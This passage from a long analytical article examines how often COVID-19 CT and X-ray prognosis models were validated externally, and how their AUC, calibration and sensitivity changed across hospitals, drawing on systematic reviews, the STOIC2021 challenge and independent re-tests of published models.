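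For the 68 papers that used traditional methods such as radiomics, the reviewers calculated a radiomics quality score out of 36 and required at least 6 points. Validation counts towards this score, and 27 of the 44 papers that failed had lost points for omitting it. Eleven of the 14 CT prognosis papers used radiomic features, so most of them had met a requirement that favoured validated models. The share with external validation is therefore probably higher among these 14 than among all CT prognosis papers of the time.

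The screen also removed some papers that the reviewers considered high-quality, in *Radiology*, *Cell* and an engineering journal, because they documented the algorithm poorly. The reviewers judged only the text of each paper, even when its authors had put the missing details in an online code repository. The counts therefore describe well-documented papers from the first nine months of the pandemic, many of them preprints that their authors may have improved later.

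### The 14 CT prognosis papers

Roberts and colleagues list the type of test for each CT prognosis paper in their data table, but they do not total the papers by type. Six papers had an external test (first authors S. Wang, Lassau, Chassagnon, Wu, Zheng and X. Wang), five had only a holdout (Yip, Chen, Goncharov, Ghosh and Yue), and three had only cross-validation (Chao, Zhu and Wei).

| First author | What the model predicts | Test | Patients or scans in the test | With the outcome |
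|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. Wang | Length of hospital stay | External, two groups | 53 and 117 | Not applicable |
| Lassau | Death, ventilation or high-flow oxygen | External, plus holdout | 135 | Unclear |
| Chassagnon | Intubation or death within 4 days | External | 157 | 31 |
| Wu | Death, ventilation or intensive care | External | 141 | 26 |
| Zheng | Death, ventilation or intensive care | External | 72 | 10 |
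| X. Wang | Survival | External | 135 | Unclear |
| Yip | Severity | Holdout | 441 | Not given |
| Chen | Acute respiratory distress syndrome | Holdout | 105 | 15 |
| Goncharov | Severity | Holdout | 38 | Not applicable |
| Ghosh | Severity | Holdout | 24 | Unclear |
| Yue | Stay of more than 10 days | Holdout, plus later patients | 5, plus 6 | 3, plus 6 |
| Chao | Intensive care | Cross-validation | 295 in five groups | 156 |
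| Zhu | Progression to severe disease | Cross-validation | Unclear | Unclear |
| Wei | Severity | Cross-validation | Unclear | Unclear |

The journal version adds one paper, by Ramtohul and colleagues, who predicted death in cancer patients with COVID-19 from the extent of lung damage on CT. They used cross-validation, so the count becomes six of 15, or 40% instead of 43%.

The number of events is known for only three of the six external tests. Those three include 370 patients, 67 of whom had the outcome. The smallest, by Zheng and colleagues, has ten patients with the outcome, so each accounts for ten percentage points of sensitivity. Readers of the review cannot judge whether the tests by Lassau and by X. Wang are large enough, because the number of events is missing.

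The test patients could also differ from the development patients in how often they had a severe outcome. In the study by Wu and colleagues, 25 of 351 development patients (7%) had one, against 26 of 141 (18%) in the external test. In Zheng's study the share fell from 21% in the development group to 14% in the test group, and in Chassagnon's it was 20% in both. Differences like those in Wu's and Zheng's studies can make predicted risks too low or too high, but only four of the 24 papers with traditional methods reported the calibration statistics needed to detect this.

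The six results cannot be averaged into one figure for performance at other hospitals because they use different measures. Lassau and Wu reported an AUC, while Zheng and X. Wang reported a C-index, a related measure that also accounts for when the outcome happened. Chassagnon reported balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. S. Wang and colleagues grouped patients by predicted length of stay and found that the groups' actual stays differed (p = 0.01). A small p-value means the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it does not measure how well the model ranks patients.

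Only the paper by Lassau and colleagues has both an internal and an external result in the table. The other five have only an external result, so the review provides little evidence of how much scores fall when a model moves from one hospital to another.

Sensitivity and specificity need extra caution, even when the test patients came from another hospital. Almost every paper with a holdout or external test reported these figures without stating the threshold used. Roberts and colleagues argue that developers should fix the threshold using the development data. Developers who instead choose the threshold that best separates the test patients are using outcomes from the new hospital to set up the model, so the hospital would get worse results in practice than the paper reports.

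### A test that is hard to classify

Yue and colleagues developed a radiomics model on 26 patients, then tested it on five others and on six patients from a later period. Roberts and colleagues classify this as a holdout with a temporal split in their table, but their text lists the paper among those that used cross-validation.

The title of Yue's paper describes a multicentre study. If the six later patients came from a hospital that supplied none of the development patients, the test was external as well as temporal, and the count should be seven of 14.

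Reclassifying the test would add almost nothing to the evidence, because all six later patients stayed in hospital for more than ten days. Without any short-stay patients, nobody can calculate an AUC or a specificity, and a model that predicted a long stay for everyone would have classified all six correctly.

Two of the five held-out patients had short stays, so specificity calculated per patient could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The table gives 89%, which must come from counting something other than patients, perhaps separate areas of damaged lung. If so, the test had less independent information than the number of areas suggests, because areas in the same patient share an outcome.

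### External tests and risk of bias

Roberts and colleagues also rated each paper's risk of bias with PROBAST, a checklist of 20 questions about prediction studies in four domains: participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. A high risk of bias in any one domain makes the overall risk high. Of the 61 papers, 54 were at high overall risk and the other seven were at unclear risk.

Eleven of the 14 CT prognosis papers were rated at high risk of bias in at least one domain, including all eight without an external test. The other three, by S. Wang, Chassagnon and X. Wang, all used an external test.

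This pattern is partly a result of the rating method, because relying on a single holdout was one of the reviewers' reasons for rating the risk of bias as high in the analysis domain. But the papers by Goncharov, Ghosh, Yip and Zhu were rated high in other domains, not in analysis, and all four were rated high for their choice of participants. Studies without an external test therefore tended to have other weaknesses too, although 14 papers are too few to say how strong the tendency is.

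The papers by Lassau, Wu and Zheng all included an external test but were still at high risk of bias. For Wu and Zheng, the problem was in the analysis. Across the whole review, common faults in that domain were too few patients with COVID-19 and a lack of proper performance measures, which testing at a second hospital does not correct.

### Prognosis compared with diagnosis

External tests were much less common among diagnosis models. Sorting all 61 papers by purpose and type of image gives these counts:

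| Papers | Number | With a reported external test |
|---|---|---|
| Prognosis from CT | 14 | 6 |
| Prognosis from X-rays | 4 | 2 |
| Diagnosis only, from CT | 21 | 3 |
| Diagnosis only, from X-rays | 22 | 2 |

Of the CT prognosis papers, 43% reported an external test, compared with five (12%) of the 43 papers that dealt only with diagnosis. Two of the CT prognosis papers, by S. Wang and by Goncharov, also included a diagnosis model, and one of the X-ray diagnosis papers also used CT scans.

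The source of the data probably explains much of the difference. Developers of a diagnosis model could download labelled images from a public collection, and 32 of the 61 papers used public data. Developers of a prognosis model also need to know what happened to each patient afterwards, so they usually have to work with hospitals to get records. A team that already has records from several hospitals can easily set aside one hospital's records for external validation.

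One of the five external tests among the diagnosis papers was not external. Kana and colleagues trained an X-ray model on two public collections and tested it on a third, the COVID-19 Radiography Database, without realising that the third contained the other two. The model had an accuracy of 99% and found every case of COVID-19, but many of the test images were also in its training data. Roberts and colleagues therefore count 12 external tests in the whole review, only four of them in papers on diagnosis alone.

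This mistake is easy to make with public images. Anyone can upload to many of the collections, and people merge existing collections and release them under new names. Roberts and colleagues call the results "Frankenstein datasets" and describe one whose creators combined several collections without noticing that one already contained another. Two datasets with different names may therefore share patients, and a developer who doesn't know this can treat them as separate sources and mistakenly report an external test.

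In another of the five, Ko and colleagues tested a CT diagnosis model on 264 external images, all from patients with COVID-19, and reported an accuracy of 97%. Because every patient had the disease, accuracy was the same as sensitivity, and the test could not detect false positives. A program that labelled every scan as COVID-19 would have scored 100%.

### What later reviews counted

Later reviews cover more of the pandemic, but they differ in which studies they include and in what they mean by validation.

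Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) provide the closest comparison in *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Deep Learning Prediction Models on COVID-19 Severity*. They searched the literature up to 30 April 2022 and included only peer-reviewed deep learning studies that disclosed their code or settings and gave enough results to reconstruct how many predictions were right and wrong. Thirteen of the studies predicted later severity, and five of these had an external test.

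Ten of the 13 used CT, including four of the five with an external test. The external test sets varied a great deal in size:

| First author | Patients in the external test | With severe disease |
|---|---|---|
| Ning | 252 | 63 |
| Fang | 133 | 54 |
| Feng | 98 | 8 |
| Xiao | 65 | 11 |

The correct count of studies with an external test is at least five of ten, because Wang and colleagues recorded only an internal test for Lassau and colleagues, who had also tested their model externally at Gustave Roussy. Even a careful review can miss an external test when a paper reports several results.

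Only one CT prognosis paper, Lassau's, appears in both this review and the 2020 one. Together the two reviews cover 23 different CT prognosis papers, of which ten (43%) had an external test. Both reviews excluded poorly documented work, so this figure still covers only the better-reported part of the literature.

Wang and colleagues also looked at how developers created internal test sets across all 23 studies in the review, including those that assessed how ill patients were at the time of the scan. Of the 18 studies with an internal test, 15 split patients at random and three split them by date. Temporal validation was therefore rare, although it requires no data from another hospital.

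Unlike many reviewers, they averaged the internal and external results separately:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Later severity, ten internal tests | 77% | 83% |
| Later severity, five external tests | 75% | 80% |
| Current severity, eight internal tests | 94% | 98% |
| Current severity, four external tests | 91% | 85% |

For models that predict later severity, the differences are small and well within chance. However, the two rows mostly describe different models, because only two of the 13 studies, by Fang and by Jiao, contributed both an internal and an external result. If the teams with the most robust models were also the ones that tested them at a second hospital, the averages would look alike even though a typical model performed worse at a new hospital.

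Models that assess current severity had clearly lower specificity in external tests. Among 100 patients without severe disease, the average model wrongly classified about two as severe in internal tests and about 15 in external tests. These models have an easier task than prognosis models because the severe disease is already present, and their higher internal scores can drop further.

External tests were also uncommon in COVID-19 prognosis studies that did not use imaging. Shakibfar, Nyberg and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-driven prediction of COVID-19-related hospitalization and death*, reviewed 39 studies that used data such as diagnoses, laboratory results and prescriptions, and excluded models based on images. Most used cross-validation, and most had neither an external test nor a calibration result. All 39 had a high risk of bias, doubtful applicability or both.

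The count by Shakibfar and colleagues may not be strictly comparable, because they define external validity as the extent to which results apply to patients in daily practice. That is a broader idea than a test on patients from another source.

Of 314 peer-reviewed studies of COVID-19 prognosis with any type of predictor, published by June 2022, 193 (61%) included some form of validation or replication. Of these, 26 only tested existing models, and 167 developed a model and tested it internally, externally or both. Because this total counts a random holdout of 50 patients the same as a test in another country, 61% is only an upper limit on the share of studies with an external test. The risk of bias was high or unclear in 312 of the 314 studies.

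COVID-PRECISE, the website of a living review that Wynants and colleagues began in 2020, covers the widest range of models, from pen-and-paper scores to AI that interprets scans. The reviewers screened more than 126,000 studies and concluded that most of those they included were probably biased and too optimistic. Their online table lists each entry's risk of bias but not its type of validation.

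One paper can also fill many rows of that table. A study by Gupta, Marks and colleagues accounts for more than 20 rows, all at low risk, so counting rows does not give the share of papers at low risk.

### Why one review reached a much milder verdict

*Prognosis of COVID-19 Using Artificial Intelligence* (Motamedian, Cheraghi and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent of these reviews and the most favourable. It includes 36 studies published before March 2023, 20 based on CT and 16 on X-rays. The reviewers rated 27 studies at low risk of bias, seven as unclear and two at high risk. They conclude that the AI methods can help doctors manage patients and allocate resources.

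They averaged the results for three outcomes, using only predictions based on images alone:

| Outcome | Models | Studies | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 7 | 4 | 71% | 69% |
| Need for ventilation | 6 | 4 | 67% | 89% |
| Severity | 13 | 9 | 88% | 89% |

Motamedian and colleagues averaged internal and external results together, so a hospital cannot use their figures to predict how a model developed elsewhere will perform. The results also varied far more than chance would explain. I², the share of the variation between studies that reflects real differences rather than sampling error, was 98% or 99% for each outcome. When I² is this high, the average is a poor guide to any particular model's performance.

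The figures for severity are also high because many of the severity studies sorted patients into groups such as mild, moderate and severe by how much of the lung was affected on the image. A model that measures damaged lung on a scan will agree well with a label based on the same scan, without predicting anything that happened later. Average sensitivity is much lower for death and ventilation, which are future events.

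The reviewers warn that the studies lack independent external validation and that they cannot recommend any model for daily practice. The first point is slightly overstated for the 36 studies as a whole, which include the work of Lassau and colleagues. They also include two X-ray studies, by Jiao and by M. Li, for which the other reviews record external tests of 475 patients and 113 images, respectively. For Jiao's model, however, Motamedian and colleagues list only the internal test set of 366 patients.

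The mild verdict on bias is largely due to how the reviewers combined their ratings. They used QUADAS-AI, a checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, with four domains: patient selection, the test being studied, the reference standard, and the flow and timing of the study. They rated a study at low risk overall if at least three domains were low, and at high risk only if a single domain was low. A study with a serious flaw in one domain could still be rated at low risk overall.

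Under the PROBAST rule, one high-risk domain is enough for a high overall rating, and a study is at low risk only if every domain is. Applying that rule to the ratings that Motamedian and colleagues published gives a very different result:

| Overall risk of bias | Their rule | PROBAST rule |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 27 | 10 |
| Unclear | 7 | 7 |
| High | 2 | 19 |

Seventeen of the 36 studies move to high risk even though no individual rating changes. Ten are still at low risk, whereas Roberts and colleagues found no low-risk studies.

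The choice of checklist probably explains part of the remaining difference. PROBAST covers statistical analysis, including the number of events and calibration, but the four QUADAS-AI domains do not. In the 2020 review, only ten of the 61 papers had a low risk of bias in the analysis domain. Wang and colleagues added PROBAST to their own review because they considered the related QUADAS-2 checklist unsuitable for prediction models.

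Reviewers can disagree even when they use the same checklist. Roberts and colleagues used PROBAST and rated the work of Lassau and colleagues at high risk of bias for both participants and outcome, while Wang and colleagues, also using PROBAST, rated the same project at low risk. The two teams read different versions, a 2020 preprint and the 2021 journal article, so revisions may explain some of the difference. But COVID-PRECISE also lists the model at high risk, while Motamedian and colleagues rate it low.

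## COVID-19 CT models tested both inside and outside their own hospitals

Few COVID-19 CT prognosis studies report both an internal and an external score for the same model. AI-severity is the best documented case because its developers published its AUC, calibration, and sensitivity and specificity at a fixed threshold for both hospitals.

### AI-severity at Kremlin-Bicêtre and Gustave Roussy

Lassau and colleagues tested the model on held-out patients from Kremlin-Bicêtre and on patients from Gustave Roussy, a cancer centre in a neighbouring suburb. The AUC was almost the same at both. The other measures changed a great deal:

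| | Kremlin-Bicêtre | Gustave Roussy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients tested | 150 | 135 |
| With a severe outcome | 44 | 40 |
| AUC | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 47% |
| Specificity | 75% | 94% |
| Positive predictive value | 54% | 76% |
| Negative predictive value | 86% | 81% |
| Calibration slope | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Calibration intercept | −0.21 | 0.53 |

The threshold for high risk was a predicted risk of 37.5% at both hospitals. At Kremlin-Bicêtre the model flagged 57 of the 150 patients, including 31 of the 44 who went on to die or to need a ventilator or high-flow oxygen. At Gustave Roussy it flagged 25 of 135, including 19 of the 40 with those outcomes, missing more than half. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole change, because the confidence intervals for specificity do not overlap (66% to 84% at Kremlin-Bicêtre and 89% to 98% at Gustave Roussy), although those for sensitivity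 overlap a little (56% to 83% and 30% to 63%).

The model underestimated risk at Gustave Roussy. It predicted an average risk of 22%, or about 30 severe cases, but 40 patients (30%) had a severe outcome. With a calibration intercept of 0.53, the model's alarm threshold of 37.5% predicted risk corresponds to a true risk of about 50%, so a patient at Gustave Roussy had to be at considerably higher risk than one at Kremlin-Bicêtre before the model raised an alarm. The confidence interval for the intercept (0.09 to 1.08) means the true risk at this threshold could be anywhere from 40% to 64%.

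The AUC did not reveal this error. When Lassau and colleagues used death alone as the outcome, the AUC rose from 0.81 at Kremlin-Bicêtre to 0.88 at Gustave Roussy, while sensitivity fell from 77% to 62%. A hospital can correct a uniform error like this by adjusting the model's intercept, but only after someone has compared the predicted risks with local outcomes.

The patients at the two hospitals differed in ways that probably matter:

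| | Kremlin-Bicêtre | Gustave Roussy |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 7% | 85% |
| Chemotherapy | 1% | 39% |
| Median oxygen saturation | 95% | 97% |
| More than a quarter of the lung affected | 41% | 26% |
| Median days of symptoms before examination | 6 | 4 |
| Treated with hydroxychloroquine | 4% | 34% |
| Severe outcome | 30% | 32% |

(These percentages cover all the patients with clinical data, including a few at Gustave Roussy who were not in the test.)

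Patients at Gustave Roussy looked healthier on the model's predictors, with more oxygen in their blood and less damage on the scan, yet they became severely ill at least as often. Something outside the model must have raised their risk. Cancer and its treatment are the obvious candidates, but Lassau and colleagues found no significant association between cancer and severity. They note that their data were poorly suited to detecting one, because most patients at Gustave Roussy had cancer and few at Kremlin-Bicêtre did. Timing may also have contributed, since a scan on the fourth day of symptoms may show less damage than one on the sixth, even in a patient who will become just as ill.

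The test was also fairly easy in some respects. Both hospitals belong to the same university, the same team collected the data at both, and the scans came from only three scanner models with similar settings. A hospital in another country with different equipment would have been a harder test of the image analysis.

Even so, the network's AUC fell less between hospitals than that of radiologists' grading. Predictions based on the radiologist's estimate of how much lung was affected had an AUC of 0.73 at Kremlin-Bicêtre and 0.66 at Gustave Roussy. The network that used only the scan had AUCs of 0.76 and 0.75. The difference between the two methods was statistically significant only at Gustave Roussy.

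### The STOIC2021 challenge

A much larger dataset let developers test models on patients whose scans they had never seen, though not at new hospitals. STOIC (Study of Thoracic CT in COVID-19) collected scans of 10,735 people with suspected COVID-19 at 20 French hospitals. According to Grand Challenge's *STOIC2021*, the website of a competition based on these data, the scans date from the first wave, in March and April 2020. *The STOIC2021 COVID-19 AI challenge* (Boulogne, Lorenz and colleagues, 2023) describes the competition, in which the task was to predict from a patient's scan, age and sex whether the patient would die or need intubation within a month.

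The organisers released 2,000 scans for training and kept the rest on their own servers, where they ran the programs that teams submitted. In the qualifying phase, a team could submit a program about once a week for a test on 200 patients and see its score on a public leaderboard. Repeated attempts let teams tune their models to the test set, so the organisers decided who qualified using a separate set of 800 patients, on which each team had one attempt. Finalists then handed over their training code. The organisers used it to train the models on 9,724 patients and tested them on the remaining 1,000, of whom 581 tested positive for the virus and 158 had a severe outcome.

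Thirty teams made 119 successful submissions to the leaderboard. Eight teams submitted training code, and training finished for six of them. The winning model had an AUC of 0.815, and an updated version of AI-severity came second with 0.810. The organisers had trained this version on STOIC patients, so its result was not an external test of AI-severity. The organisers' own simple baseline scored 0.775.

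Hiding the test patients protected the result from overfitting to the test set and from most kinds of leakage, but the test was still internal. Boulogne and colleagues drew every test set at random from the same database, so the test patients came from the same 20 hospitals and the same two months as the training patients. If the organisers had reserved all the patients from four or five hospitals for testing, the same data could have shown how well the models transferred to new hospitals. Boulogne and colleagues acknowledge that they had no public dataset for external validation, and that the competition gave teams no reason to work on calibration.

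The competition also gave a small example of how an AUC depends on which patients are tested. The average of the three best models had an AUC of 0.817 on all 581 infected patients. With the same models and hospitals, the AUC was 0.783 on the 367 patients whose infection was visible on the scan and who had been scanned without contrast dye. Leaving out infected patients whose lungs looked clear probably made the group more alike in risk, which lowers the AUC of even a well-calibrated model. But the confidence interval for the smaller group runs from 0.71 to 0.85, so chance could also explain the difference.

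### A French model in Belgium and Germany

One of the competing teams tested its model abroad. Dirks, Bossa and colleagues (2025), in *Development and multicentric external validation of a prognostic COVID-19 severity model*, used a logistic regression on age, sex and measurements from the scan. The measurements were the share of the lung with hazy or dense damage, together with statistics on the brightness of damaged and healthy tissue. Before going abroad, the team tested the regression on STOIC patients in several ways:

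| Test | Source of the patients | With a severe outcome | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-fold cross-validation | STOIC, public data | About 240 | 0.74 |
| Holdout, used to choose the model | STOIC, public data | About 60 | 0.82 |
| Leaderboard set | STOIC, hidden data | 30 | 0.75 |
| Qualifying set | STOIC, hidden data | 118 | 0.78 |
| External set | Belgium and Germany | 432 | 0.74 |

Half of the 0.08 drop in AUC between the holdout and the external test occurred before the model was tested outside France, so the move to new hospitals does not explain the whole drop. Five versions of the regression, each with a different set of features, had tied at 0.74 in cross-validation. The team then scored all five on the holdout, where they reached 0.71, 0.72, 0.73, 0.74 and 0.82, and kept the best one. Because the team used the holdout to choose the model, 0.82 was no longer a fair estimate of its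 performance. The highest score in such a comparison usually reflects chance as well as model quality. With about 60 severe cases, the margin of error on each AUC is roughly ±0.07.

The winning model's lead over each of the other four was statistically significant, so the team had some reason to trust it. But cross-validation on four times as many patients had shown no lead. The model's AUC was 0.78 on the qualifying set, which was not used to choose it.

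The AUC comparison that isolates the change of hospital is therefore 0.78 against 0.74, but even this gap is uncertain. The qualifying set had 118 severe cases, which gives its AUC a margin of error of about 0.05 either way, and the confidence interval for the external AUC is 0.72 to 0.77. These figures are compatible with no true loss or with a loss of 0.08 or more.

Training the regression on more patients from the same hospitals made little difference to its performance. In the final phase of the competition, the organisers retrained it on 9,724 patients instead of 2,000, and it scored 0.76 on the last test set.

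Dirks and colleagues also built a deep network. It outperformed the regression in cross-validation (0.79), but not on the holdout (0.81) or the leaderboard set (0.74). They preferred the regression partly because they expected a simpler model to transfer better. They did not evaluate the network in Belgium and Germany, so this expectation remains untested.

Of the 1,318 patients in the external set, 982 came from Liège, 308 from Brussels and only 28 from Heidelberg. The single AUC of 0.74 therefore mostly reflects performance at the Liège hospital, and it does not show how much performance varied between the three hospitals.

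The team measured the AUC and the average precision, which summarises positive predictive value across thresholds, but not calibration. Calibration matters here because 33% of the external patients had a severe outcome, compared with 25% of the infected patients in the STOIC training data. If the external patients' scans and ages do not account for the difference, the predicted risks were too low, as they were for AI-severity at Gustave Roussy.

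Dirks and colleagues report results at one threshold, chosen to miss few severe cases. The model flagged 405 of the 432 patients who became severely ill, but also 695 of the 886 who did not. Because it flagged 1,100 of 1,318 patients at this threshold, it could hardly help a hospital ration intensive care beds. A more natural use would be to identify patients who can safely go home, but 27 of the 218 patients it did not flag (12%) became severely ill.

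### Later variants

The STOIC patients fell ill before the later variants had spread, and few of the external patients fell ill much later. Dirks and colleagues report separate AUCs for the later groups, 0.86 in 40 patients from the delta period and 0.82 in 35 from the omicron period, and conclude that performance did not drop.

Only three of the delta patients and six of the omicron patients had a severe outcome, which is too few to support this conclusion. With three severe outcomes, the rank of a single patient can move the AUC by up to a third, and the true AUC in either group could plausibly be as low as 0.6. The team also assigned variants by date, without genetic tests, and used the epidemic in Belgium as a guide to Germany as well. The results give no sign that the model stopped working, but a serious decline could easily have gone undetected.

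Vaccination also complicates external validation, because it changes how often patients with the same predictor values become severely ill. De Smet, De Smet and colleagues, in *AI-derived CT biomarker score for robust COVID-19 mortality prediction*, developed a model to predict death using data from 252 first-wave patients in Brussels and validated it externally on unvaccinated patients. Restricting validation to unvaccinated patients makes the comparison with the first wave cleaner, but the result is less informative for a hospital whose patients are mostly vaccinated.

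### A rival model on the same patients

Dirks and colleagues also tested a second model, Maastricht University Model 3 (MUM3), on their external set of 1,318 patients in Belgium and Germany. MUM3 is a publicly available regression that needs only the patient's age and a score for how much of each lung lobe is affected. Its AUC was 0.83 in its developers' internal validation and 0.68 (confidence interval 0.65 to 0.71) on the external set.

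Several things besides the change of hospital could have contributed to this fall of 0.15. The MUM3 developers had 299 patients from one Chinese centre and used a fifth of them for internal validation, so the figure of 0.83 comes from about 60 people. They also predicted a broader outcome, which included shock, organ failure and admission to intensive care as well as ventilation and death. Dirks and colleagues consider this difference negligible, because only 4% of their patients went to intensive care without being intubated. Dirks and colleagues also computed the lung score with their own software. If it outlines damaged areas differently from the method used in development, some of the fall is due to measurement.

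The testers also had an interest in the result, because they were using MUM3 as the benchmark for their own model. Their model scored 0.74 on the same patients, against 0.68 for MUM3, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But their model had been trained on European patients and on the exact outcome used in the test, and MUM3 had been trained on neither. The comparison is therefore good evidence for using their model in Liège, but weaker evidence that their method was better.

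### Overlap through the lung-outlining step

Many CT models work in two stages. One network outlines the damaged lung, and a second model uses measurements from that outline to estimate the patient's risk. Developers usually exclude test patients from the second model's training data but are less careful about excluding them from the first's.

Dirks and colleagues trained their outlining network partly on 69 scans from icovid, the European project that also supplied their external patients. Some of those scans may have come from the same hospitals as the external patients, in which case the network had already been trained on images from those hospitals' scanners.

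The overlap between training and test data is clearer in *AI-Driven CT-based quantification, staging and short-term outcome prediction* (2020), an early version of the study by Chassagnon's team. The team fitted the prognosis model to 383 patients from three university hospitals and tested it on 85 from three others. However, they had already used all 15 patients from one of the test hospitals to train or tune the outlining network. The network was not trained on those patients' outcomes, so the effect on the result is probably small, but its outlines were likely to be better for them than for patients at a new hospital.

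### Nineteen centres, split two ways

Shiri, Salimi and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 prognostic modeling using CT radiomic features and machine learning algorithms*, used radiomic features of the whole lung to predict survival in 14,339 patients from 19 centres. Unlike the STOIC organisers, they split their data by hospital as well as at random, and they compared ten ways of dividing it.

The main analysis used 70% of each centre's patients for training and the other 30% for testing. The best combination of feature selection method and classifier had an AUC of 0.83 (confidence interval 0.81 to 0.85) in 4,301 test patients. Every centre had patients in both sets, so this is internal validation despite the number of centres.

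They also left out one centre at a time. In the team's first analysis, the best combination then had an average AUC of 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.084. Sensitivity averaged 77% with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. (That combination used logistic regression. In the published version a random forest did best in this test, so the final figures may differ slightly.)

The average loss is therefore small, about 0.03. The spread between centres matters more to a hospital considering the model. If the AUCs follow a normal distribution, about two-thirds of new centres would measure an AUC between 0.72 and 0.88, and about one in eight would measure one below 0.70. Part of the spread is noise from centres with few deaths, so the true differences between centres are smaller. The AUC of the ISARIC 4C model varied far less between British regions, but a region has far more patients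 than a hospital, so its AUC is much less noisy.

Both of Shiri's scores are also slightly inflated. The team tried 28 combinations of feature selection and classifier, and the main score for each test comes from the combination that did best on it. The 0.82 for the STOIC-trained regression was selected in the same way, but the effect should be much weaker here because there were thousands of test patients.

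### Other paired results

In the 2020 review by Roberts and colleagues, Lassau's was the only CT prognosis paper with both an internal and an external score. The review's data table also contains pairs for models that diagnosed COVID-19 or graded its severity on X-rays:

| First author | Task | Measure | Internal | External |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang (290 external images) | Diagnosis from CT | AUC | 0.93 | 0.81 |
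| Wang (2,120 external images) | Diagnosis from CT | AUC | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Ko | Diagnosis from CT | Accuracy | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Elaziz | Diagnosis from X-rays | Accuracy | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Li (113 external images) | Severity from X-rays | Correlation | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Li (111 external images) | Severity from X-rays | Correlation | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The fall from 0.93 to 0.81 is the clearest because the confidence intervals (0.90 to 0.96 and 0.71 to 0.84) do not overlap. In the larger Wang study, specificity stayed at 85% while sensitivity fell from 97% to 92%, so the model missed eight in every 100 infected patients instead of three.

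The other rows are harder to interpret. All of Ko's external patients had COVID-19, so the internal and external accuracies measure different things. Roberts and colleagues could not establish how many images were in either of Elaziz's tests. The two Li models' scores did not fall in external testing, but those scores are correlations between predicted and assigned severity, and a model can grade X-rays consistently at two hospitals without being able to predict patients' outcomes. All the CT models in the table performed worse externally and the X-ray models did not, but six models with different tasks and measures are too few to show that X-ray models transfer better.

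Dirks and colleagues summarise internal and external results for two more CT prognosis models. The Maastricht team's fullest model, which added clinical and laboratory data to the scan, had an AUC of 0.90 in internal validation and between 0.84 and 0.93 in five external sets, with 426 patients from eight centres in China, Italy and Belgium. Fang's model had an AUC of 0.92 in cross-validation. Its AUC was 0.86 when it was trained at one hospital and applied at another, but only after the team had adapted it using ten patients with known outcomes from the second hospital. Without this adaptation, the model might well have done worse.

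### Why published pairs may be a favourable selection

Most of the CT prognosis models lost 0.06 or less in AUC when tested outside their own hospitals, and AI-severity lost nothing. However, there are reasons to expect a typical model to do worse than these published ones.

Developers usually run both tests themselves and see the external result before they decide what to publish. If a model scores 0.85 at their own hospital and 0.65 at a partner hospital, they can abandon it, report only the internal score, or change the model until it works at both. If they change it, the partner hospital has in effect become part of the development data, although the paper may still call the test external. They can do any of this without being dishonest, and a reader cannot detect it from the paper.

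The choice of partner hospital also matters, because a team can most easily get records from hospitals it already works with, and these tend to share its region, its language and often its treatment protocols. The two AI-severity hospitals are an example, although their patients were very different.

Reviews can add further selection. Roberts and colleagues recorded the best performance reported in each paper, so when developers tried several versions of a model, the table shows the most successful one.

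The external results for the Maastricht models may partly reflect who did the testing. One model kept most or all of its performance when its own developers tested it at other hospitals, while MUM3's performance fell from 0.83 to 0.68 when another team tested it. But the two models use different predictors, and the 0.83 comes from a very small test, so the difference could have other causes. Stronger evidence would have to come from researchers who test many published models on the same patients and have no model of their own to promote.

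## Independent re-tests of many published models

When one team runs many published models on the same patients, the developers no longer choose the test hospital or decide whether the result is published. Two large studies have done this for COVID-19 prognosis. None of the models they tested uses CT, and nearly all use only clinical data, such as age, oxygen saturation and blood tests.

### Twenty-two models at one London hospital

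*Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults* (Gupta, Marks and colleagues, 2020) took its models from the living review by Wynants and colleagues. Gupta's team rebuilt each model from its published description and applied it to 411 adults admitted to University College Hospital London between February and April 2020. Of these patients, 115 (28%) died and 180 (44%) deteriorated, meaning they died or needed a ventilator, high-flow oxygen or similar breathing support.

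Five of the 22 models were general scores from before the pandemic, such as NEWS2, which hospital staff calculate from pulse, breathing rate and other bedside observations. The other 17 were specific to COVID-19, and developers had built ten of those on data from China. For comparison, the team also tested five single measurements, including age and oxygen saturation. These are some of the results:

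| Model or measurement | Predicts | AUC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS2 | Deterioration within 1 day | 0.78 | – | – |
| Carr, final version | Deterioration within 14 days | 0.78 | 1.04 | 0.33 |
| Oxygen saturation alone | Deterioration in hospital | 0.76 | – | – |
| Zhang | Deterioration in hospital | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Huang | Deterioration in hospital | 0.67 | 0.18 | −4.26 |
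| Age alone | Death in hospital | 0.76 | – | – |
| Xie | Death in hospital | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Hu | Death in hospital | 0.74 | 0.33 | −1.07 |
| Yan | Death | 0.58 | – | – |

None of the ten models that predict death had a higher AUC than the patient's age alone. Their developers' own results had suggested much better performance. *Predicting In-Hospital Mortality in Severe COVID-19*, a review of 71 studies that developed models for death from COVID-19, describes the performance those studies reported in their own patients as very good to outstanding.

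Calibration was worse than one would expect from the AUCs. Gupta and colleagues could calculate a calibration slope for nine models. Six of the slopes were below 0.6, which means those models' predictions were far too extreme. Huang's model had the largest error in average risk. Its calibration intercept was −4.26, so a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to a true risk of about 11%.

Some of that error comes from a mismatch in outcomes. Huang and colleagues predicted progression to "severe" disease, which included any patient with an oxygen saturation of 93% or less. At least half of the London patients with a recorded value were already below that level when they arrived. Gupta and colleagues tested the model against breathing support or death, which is rarer, so the model was bound to overestimate the risk.

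They also compared the models by net benefit, a measure that weighs correct alarms against false ones:

net benefit = correct alarms per patient − false alarms per patient × *p*/(1 − *p*)

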